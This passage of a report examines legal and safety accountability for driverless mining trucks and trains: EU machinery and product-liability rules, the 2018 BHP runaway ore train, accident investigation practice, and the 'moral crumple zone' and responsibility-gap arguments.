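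The rules on restarting may be more useful. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if doing so does not create a hazard, and foreseeable human error must not create one either. Depending on the maker's risk assessment, the machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both. Under these rules, the maker of the trucks in the December 2019 boarding near miss would have had to explain why the trucks could not detect a person at the ladder, when the maker could foresee that people would come to recover stopped trucks.

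### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 but did not change Section 3.2.4. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes the rules for artificial intelligence that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a camera system that detects people. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its detailed requirements for high-risk systems directly to such a system. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that workers' protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

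Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* is a little unfair in calling the interval a "two-year limbo". The AI Act's own requirements for AI in products now start on 2 August 2028 too, after the same amendment postponed them from August 2027, so the real loss is one year. The article's more serious concern is that a narrow definition of "safety component" could exclude important systems. Under the amended AI Act, software used solely to optimise performance does not qualify as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Dispatch software for haul trucks is designed to optimise performance, but a failure could send a truck down a road where people are working, so it should fall within the exception, though its supplier may disagree.

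It is also unclear which machines need an outside check before sale. The Regulation requires one for safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, but does not define the phrase. A maker that trains an obstacle detector in the factory and then stops it learning could argue that the detector's behaviour is not self-evolving.

A separate package would amend the Regulation's paperwork rules, mainly to allow more digital documents. Negotiators reached a provisional deal that still needed formal approval, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*.

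### When a change makes the mine the manufacturer

Under the Regulation, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine in the course of business becomes its legal manufacturer. The modification can be physical or digital, and it has to meet three conditions:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
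- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The table applies these conditions to three changes, using the braking rate of 2 metres per second squared from the earlier stopping-distance example.

| Condition | Driverless kit on an older truck | Planned fix for a display fault | Update raising a truck's speed limit from 40 to 50 km/h |
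|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen by the maker | Almost certainly | No | Depends on the maker's original plans |
| New hazard or greater risk | Yes, as nobody is in the cab to see a person | It should not | Yes, as braking distance grows from 31 to 48 metres |
| New protection needed | Yes, obstacle detection connected to the brakes | No | Perhaps, if the sensors cannot see far enough |
| Substantial modification | Yes | No | Unclear |

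If Roy Hill's 78 converted trucks and the six at the EACON project worked in Europe, fitting their driverless kits would clearly raise the question of who counts as the manufacturer. Whoever carried out the conversion would have to assess the risks, prepare technical documents and keep them for at least 10 years, follow the required approval procedure, and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the truck complied. The manufacturer could be the mine if its own mechanics fitted the kit, but would more likely be the kit's supplier if the supplier did the conversion.

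This could be an unpleasant surprise for a mine that thought it was only buying equipment. The truck's original maker knows how the brakes and steering behave, but has little reason to share that knowledge with a company fitting a competitor's system. The mine and the supplier therefore need to agree before work starts on who will sign the declaration.

A mine can also become a manufacturer without modifying a truck. The Regulation treats several machines as one if somebody has arranged and controlled them to function as an integral whole, and a company that makes machinery for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A mine that combined one company's trucks with another's dispatch software might therefore be a manufacturer, though a mine that bought a complete system from one supplier probably would not.

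Over-the-air updates, which a supplier sends to trucks by radio, are harder to classify. During the Commission's consultation, some national authorities wanted to require a new approval for any update that affected safety and that the maker had not foreseen in its risk assessment. The final definition is narrower because of the condition about new protection. An update could make a truck more dangerous and still fall outside the definition if nobody considered extra protection necessary, which gives suppliers some reason not to look closely at whether it is needed.

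The supplier normally writes a software update and the mine agrees to install it. The Regulation does not specify which of them "carries out" the modification, but the supplier is the better answer because it knows what changed in the code. If a mine's own engineers replaced the obstacle detection software with a product the truck's maker had not approved, however, the mine would be responsible. Ordinary edits to the mine's digital map should not count as modifications, since every maker expects its customers to make them.

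After an accident, investigators will need to know which software a truck was running. The Regulation requires the machine to identify its installed safety software and collect evidence of any change to it. Makers must also enable a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. This log is only for showing the authorities that the machine complies, so the Regulation does not entitle the mine to a copy.

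### ISO 17757 and the people in the system

The 2019 edition of the international standard ISO 17757 covers braking, steering and stopping, as well as positioning, the digital terrain map, obstacle detection, navigation, task planning, communications and the supervisor's system. This broad scope suits mines well, because few of the published incidents came from a truck's mechanical parts alone.

Compliance with ISO 17757 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the EU, a machine that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that standard covers. ISO 17757 would have this effect only if the EU published its reference in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard.

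Haight and Burgess-Limerick criticise such standards for concentrating on the technology and neglecting how people and machines work together. They want mines and suppliers to plan staffing, training, displays and procedures together with the equipment, starting before the purchase. Problems at two mines support their criticism. Neither the flood of alarms at Northparkes nor the small pictures on the trainee's screen at Wilpinjong came from a broken part. The standard does address people in its rule about accidental mode changes, but a designer can follow that rule and still produce a display that a busy controller misreads.

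A test would help more than another general statement about good design. A supplier could put an experienced controller in charge of 25 simulated trucks, add ordinary radio traffic and a network outage, and then place a person on foot near one of the trucks. It could measure how long the controller takes to notice, just as it can measure a braking distance. If the controller often fails to notice at all, the supplier should not rely on supervision to protect people on foot.

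### Who pays when a machine injures a worker

The EU's 2024 product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, a point previously disputed, whether the maker installs it in a truck or supplies it separately. A maker can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, if it still controlled updates.

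An injured field worker must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against that kind of injury. Section 3.2.4 could therefore matter in a damages claim. If a truck started on a remote command while its supervisor could not see the area, and hit a worker, the worker would have a strong initial argument that the truck was defective.

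If the mine was also at fault, the maker still owes the worker the same amount, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the mine. The worker's own fault can reduce the award. A mining company cannot use the directive to claim for a wrecked truck, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it into service, is also liable as a manufacturer under this directive. For a mine that fitted its own driverless kit, the practical effect depends on national rules about workplace accidents. In Germany, for example, injured workers generally cannot sue their employer unless the employer caused the injury deliberately. Accident insurance pays instead, and the insurer may pursue an outside manufacturer. Depending on the country, a contractor's employee might be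 better placed to sue the mine.

Australia offers injured workers much less. Its consumer law also makes manufacturers liable for unsafe goods without proof of negligence, but not for losses the worker could recover through workers' compensation. A field worker hit by a driverless truck in the Pilbara would usually have to prove that the maker was negligent, while knowing far less about the software than the maker does.

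### What contracts are known to say

No complete contract between a mining company and a supplier of driverless trucks appears to be public. Companies announce the number of trucks and the tonnes hauled, but not who pays after a collision or who can refuse an update. The 2015 Western Australian code describes how the mining company and the supplier should divide the work, but only for some tasks, such as specifying and checking the radio network.

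A mining company cannot transfer its safety duty to a supplier by contract. Western Australia also bans insurance and indemnities against safety fines, so a supplier cannot agree to pay them. Under the EU directive, a maker cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. Contracts can therefore mostly settle only who compensates whom, along with practical matters such as access to data.

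The outcome of a large claim could depend on the definition of "the system". If the term covered only the supplier's software, as it may have in Fortescue's statement about Christmas Creek, the mine would have to pay for radio network failures and control room mistakes. A broader definition might make the supplier responsible for a network it did not build.

A mine should at least insist on the right to test an update on a few trucks before the whole fleet gets it and to go back to the previous version. It also needs a copy of the trucks' logs that the supplier cannot alter. Otherwise, the mine would have to get the evidence of what went wrong from a company that might be at fault.

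## How accidents are investigated and who is blamed

After a serious accident, the company that ran the machine usually holds most of the evidence and gives the first public explanation. A worker can lose their job because of that explanation years before an independent investigator finishes checking it. The best-documented case in Australian mining is a BHP ore train that ran away in November 2018. The train had a driver, but its automatic systems mattered as much as the driver's actions. Controllers in Perth deliberately derailed the train to stop it.

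### The runaway of 5 November 2018

The train had 268 loaded wagons, four locomotives and one driver. BHP had added electronic brake control to the ordinary air brakes on its trains. A cable along the train carried brake commands to a device on each wagon, and each device had its own battery. The sequence below comes from the ATSB's final report, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022).

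At about 3.38 am, a cable connector near the front came apart. The electronic brakes went on automatically, and the train stopped on the steepest downhill stretch of that part of the line. The driver radioed the controller in Perth, who closed the neighbouring track, told the driver to apply the handbrakes on every wagon and sent a maintenance crew to start applying them from the rear. The driver set the locomotive's own brake and got out at 3.53 am without moving the main brake handle to its emergency position, which would have vented the train's air pipe and held the wagons with the air brakes as well.

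The devices behind the broken connection shut down after 60 minutes and released their brakes, as their makers had designed them to. By then the driver had applied about 110 handbrakes in 45 minutes, and at that pace he would have needed nearly two hours to apply all 268. The maintenance crew was applying handbrakes to the wrong train, an empty one that had stopped nearby.

The loaded train rolled away with nobody on board. Its automatic train protection detected the movement and signalled for braking, but the signal could reach only the electronic brakes, which no longer held most of the wagons. The train reached 162 km/h. Controllers told the drivers of three trains ahead to stop, get out and move to safety. They then set the track to switch the runaway to the other line, and it derailed at 144 km/h after travelling about 91 kilometres. The crash destroyed 245 wagons, two locomotives and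 2 kilometres of track, but nobody was hurt.

### BHP's account and the investigators' account

BHP's chief executive, Andrew Mackenzie, first spoke of "multiple system failures", according to AMSJ's *BHP opens up about cause of the runaway train*. Later that month Edgar Basto, who ran the company's iron ore business in the state, said that the emergency air brake "was not engaged as required by the relevant operating procedure" and that the electric brakes had released after an hour (Engineering News' *BHP blames driver error, brake problem for runaway train wreck*).

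BHP dismissed the driver, who went to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. SBS's *Settlement after BHP train derailment* reported that the two sides settled confidentially in February 2019, a month before the ATSB published even its preliminary report, *Runaway loaded ore train M02712* (2019). Basto then attributed the accident to "procedural non-compliance by the driver as well as integration issues" with the brakes, according to Mining Weekly's *BHP crew applied brakes to wrong ore train before runaway crash*.

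The final report came three years later and explained the same events differently.

| Question | BHP in 2018 and 2019 | ATSB in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Why were the air brakes off? | The driver did not follow the procedure | The driver left out one step of a task done from memory, and BHP had not explained why the step mattered |
| Why did the electronic brakes release? | They released automatically after an hour | They were designed to, and BHP staff had learned this in March 2017 |
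| Why did the backup fail? | There were "integration issues" | BHP had not worked out how its braking and train protection systems would interact in some faults |

BHP's statements were accurate but left out what the company had known. In March 2017, another loaded train stopped near the same place with a similar fault. BHP staff ran tests the next day, and the supplier confirmed the 60-minute release. A week later, BHP told drivers to move the handle to emergency, but the instruction did not include the reason. It was the last of 13 instructions on brake emergencies in about three years, and drivers did not have to carry a copy.

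After the runaway, BHP reviewed it and 13 other occasions when this kind of fault had taken more than an hour to fix. Drivers had missed the step on 8 of the other 13, so a different driver would probably have missed it too. The locomotives had recorded the handle's position each time, but nobody at BHP was checking the data systematically.

Some evidence counts against the driver. In a written test ten weeks before the accident, the driver answered that the handle should go to emergency before anyone walked the train, to prevent a runaway. The driver later told investigators that they had learned the reason for this step only after the accident. The test answer and the later statement are hard to reconcile, although the test question was about a train the driver was converting back to air brakes. People also forget answers they once got right, and this driver was on a sixth night shift in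 a row. The ATSB thought the driver was probably fatigued but could not determine whether fatigue contributed to the accident.

The bureau considered the train controller best placed to check the driver's actions, because the two were already talking. One question over the radio would have been enough, but BHP's procedure did not require the controller to ask it. BHP now requires drivers to complete a form and confirm the steps with a colleague before leaving the cab. It has also developed software that lets the train protection system apply the air brakes, which is a better remedy because it works even if both people forget.

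The ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022) attributes the accident to weak change management and risk assessment and to unclear communication with drivers. Of the seven contributing factors in the bureau's final report, five concern BHP's management or the design of its trains, one the connector and one the driver. The bureau does not apportion blame, but on these facts BHP is much more answerable than the driver, because it knew that the brakes would release and relied on drivers remembering a single step to prevent a runaway.

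### Who investigates a driverless accident

The Australian rail industry's standards body, RISSB (2018), lists five parties that may investigate a rail accident: the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the rail regulator ONRSR, the police, a coroner and the railway company. The ATSB looks for safety lessons and publishes detailed reports. ONRSR also looks for breaches of the law and may prosecute. A company's inquiry usually stays private. A coroner gets involved only when somebody dies, so a driverless train crash that kills nobody may never be publicly examined.

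The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) can start only a limited number of rail investigations a year and gives priority to mainline passenger trains, according to its *Rail safety investigation in Australia*. In September 2022, a driverless Rio Tinto train derailed on the line from the Gudai-Darri mine. The ATSB declined to investigate because it thought it unlikely to find safety issues "that would provide public benefit", according to AMSJ's *Mining giant investigates driverless vehicle accident*. The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator said any further action would depend on how the company responded to its own internal findings, so the company's private inquiry became the main investigation.

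Mining Review's *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident* reports ONRSR's early assessment that the train's automated safety systems had operated as required. This is weak reassurance, because BHP's train protection also worked as designed in 2018, when it sent a braking request to a system that could not carry it out.

The ATSB also did not investigate the Rio Tinto collision of May 2024. Ten weeks earlier, a crewed BHP train had run into the back of another near Port Hedland at no more than 12 km/h, without injury or damage. The bureau did investigate that collision, and published *Low-speed collision between trains MO5519A and MO5519B* (2024) within the year. The BHP investigation was short and probably cheap, and ONRSR was already looking into the Rio Tinto collision. But the bureau's own guidance is that an accident's severity does not necessarily indicate how much investigators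 can learn from it. By that standard, the suspected override of a driverless train's signalling at Rio Tinto deserved at least as much attention as the drowsy driver at BHP.

ONRSR's work is much less visible. In the year to June 2025, it recorded 881 occurrences in its more serious category, began 24 formal investigations and laid charges in three cases. Its account of that year's key investigations does not mention Rio Tinto. The three cases that led to charges dated from July 2022 to January 2023, so ONRSR's long silence about the May 2024 collision may only mean that it is still deciding whether to prosecute.

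Other railways also miss safety lessons when nobody publishes findings. Fifteen days after the BHP runaway, ONRSR sent operators an alert asking them to check whether their brakes had the 60-minute release. The regulator could warn them as specifically about overrides without revealing its evidence or accusing anyone. It issued no safety alerts in the year from July 2024, though it published 12 less urgent safety messages.

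The government is reviewing the rail safety law, and transparency is one of the review's themes. The regulator, ONRSR, responded to the proposals in its *Submission to Consultation* (April 2026). A useful change would be to require ONRSR to publish its findings on any collision involving a driverless train once it has decided whether to prosecute.

The ATSB investigates accidents involving aircraft, ships and railways, while mining regulators investigate those involving haul trucks. The regulators' reports range from a one-paragraph summary to the detailed report on the Wilpinjong dozer collision, which shows that a regulator with powers to prosecute can still publish a thorough account.

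### The records that establish who decided what

An investigator needs several kinds of record, because each leaves something out.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Command log | Who sent which command to which machine, and when | What the sender intended |
| Screen replay | What the controller could see and which options the software offered | Whether the controller looked |
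| Approval record | Who agreed to a command or a change | Whether they checked it |
| Radio and telephone recordings | Who warned whom, and in what order | What people noticed but did not mention |
| Machine log | Which commands arrived and what the machine did | Why the designers made it respond that way |
| Design and change records | Who accepted a known risk, and for what reason | Whether field workers understood it |

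For the May 2024 collision, the log should show which train the override was addressed to, and a replay should show whether the controller's screen made the mistake easy. An investigator would also need records of the supervisor's approval, the mayday call and any later command to stop the train, all timed by the same clock. Without a common clock, the investigator may be unable to tell whether anyone had time to act on the warning.

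Locomotive data and radio traffic let the ATSB reconstruct the driver's night in 2018 almost minute by minute. Decisions BHP's managers had made years earlier were much harder to trace. BHP could not retrieve the risk assessments from the brake project or supply any record of a risk assessment for the 2017 instruction, so the ATSB could not determine why the company had overlooked how the systems would interact.

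Drivers' and controllers' actions are recorded automatically, but a manager's decision leaves a record only if somebody writes it down and keeps it. This imbalance pushes blame towards the people at the controls. If a company cannot produce the risk assessment for a safety-critical change, a regulator should be willing to treat its absence as evidence that nobody did one properly.

Automatic records can mislead too. In the low-speed BHP collision, the locomotive recorded the driver acknowledging four alerts before the impact, but the driver remembered none of them and had probably been falling asleep. A supervisor's click on an "approve" button also doesn't prove that the supervisor was paying attention. The record would be better evidence if the supervisor had to type the train's number and location.

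### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern in how people explain accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone collapses to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for an accident, even if that person had little control over what happened, and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

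Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed because the light showed only that the command to close it had been sent. Many accounts still blamed the operators. A controller in Perth can be in a similar position if the screen shows that a command was sent but not whether the truck carried it out.

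Part of the 2018 accident fits this pattern closely. The driver lost their job within about three months, before any independent findings, and the company's part in the accident became clear only in 2022. BHP had also not told drivers about the 60-minute release, which was vital information.

But the driver did have control and could have prevented the runaway by moving the handle, which would have taken a second. BHP also admitted from the beginning that its systems had failed, so it did not put all the blame on one person. The driver lacked information and support, which is a little different from the lack of control that Elish describes.

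One objection to Elish is that the nearest human is sometimes the right person to blame. If every mistake counts as a failure of the system, a controller who knowingly ignores a warning can escape responsibility. One test is whether other people with the same training and information would have done the same. For the 2018 driver, the record of 8 omissions in 13 strongly suggests that they would. Because the settlement is confidential, the public cannot know whether BHP had other grounds for the dismissal.

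When the cab is empty, the nearest human is usually a controller or a field worker. On a driverless train with the same brake fault, there would be no driver to forget the handle, so software or a controller would have to apply the air brakes. If the designers had left out that step, every train would have the same flaw, and it would be harder to present the result as one person's lapse.

### The responsibility gap

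The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. Either the maker or the operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules as it works, so eventually neither can predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover all the harm they cause.

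The 2018 accident does not fit this argument, because the train had no learning system. The brakes released under a fixed rule, and the supplier could explain the release within a day of BHP's tests. Some people at BHP knew the rule, but others who needed to know it did not, which is an ordinary management failure.

Matthias's argument does not cover most of the machinery discussed so far, because permission lines, safety bubbles, radio timeouts and railway interlockings follow rules that somebody wrote. These systems can be complicated enough to surprise their designers, but a surprise alone does not remove responsibility, which depends on whether somebody should have found the problem by testing or by asking the supplier.

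Matthias's argument comes closer to applying to obstacle detectors that use machine learning. If the maker stops a detector from learning before it leaves the factory, engineers can test it like any other fixed product, but they may be unable to explain why it misses a particular person. If it keeps learning at the mine, earlier tests may no longer show how it behaves, and Matthias's argument applies in full.

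People can foresee that a detector will make mistakes without being able to foresee each one. If a detector misses one person in 10,000 and a mine's trucks come across people on foot 50 times a day, the mine should expect a miss about every 200 days. Whoever decides to rely on that detector without a second safeguard is responsible for the decision, although nobody could have predicted which person it would miss. If the detector keeps learning, its owner can limit what it may change and retest it at intervals. Whoever skips either step is responsible for that decision too.

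Another reply is that a company can be held to a duty without proof that any particular person was at fault. Safety law already largely works this way. In December 2019, a driver for the freight company Pacific National died at Jumperkine, north-east of Perth, after passing a signal at danger and hitting a stationary train. The ATSB's *Train collision highlights shared responsibility of train drivers and operators* (2024) describes managing fatigue as a duty of both drivers and companies. ONRSR charged the company under the rail safety law, although the driver had passed the signal. It later accepted a published set of safety commitments instead of continuing the prosecution, according to the amended version of Pacific National's *Enforceable Voluntary Undertaking* (2026).

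Placing the duty on the company works well for the BHP runaway. The lost documents make it hard to say which engineer or manager should have noticed how the brakes and the train protection would interact. That matters less here, because BHP as an organisation knew about the release and could have added a check.

Holding the company responsible is less satisfying for people who want somebody to deserve the blame, because a fine falls on shareholders and the managers who made the decision may have moved on. If a company took every reasonable precaution with a learning machine that still killed someone, it would have committed no offence under Australian safety law, so Matthias would be right that nobody was to blame. The same can happen with a machine that does not learn, such as a truck with a hidden crack that no reasonable inspection would find. The family would still need compensation and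 an explanation of the death, and the law can require a company to provide both without finding anybody guilty.
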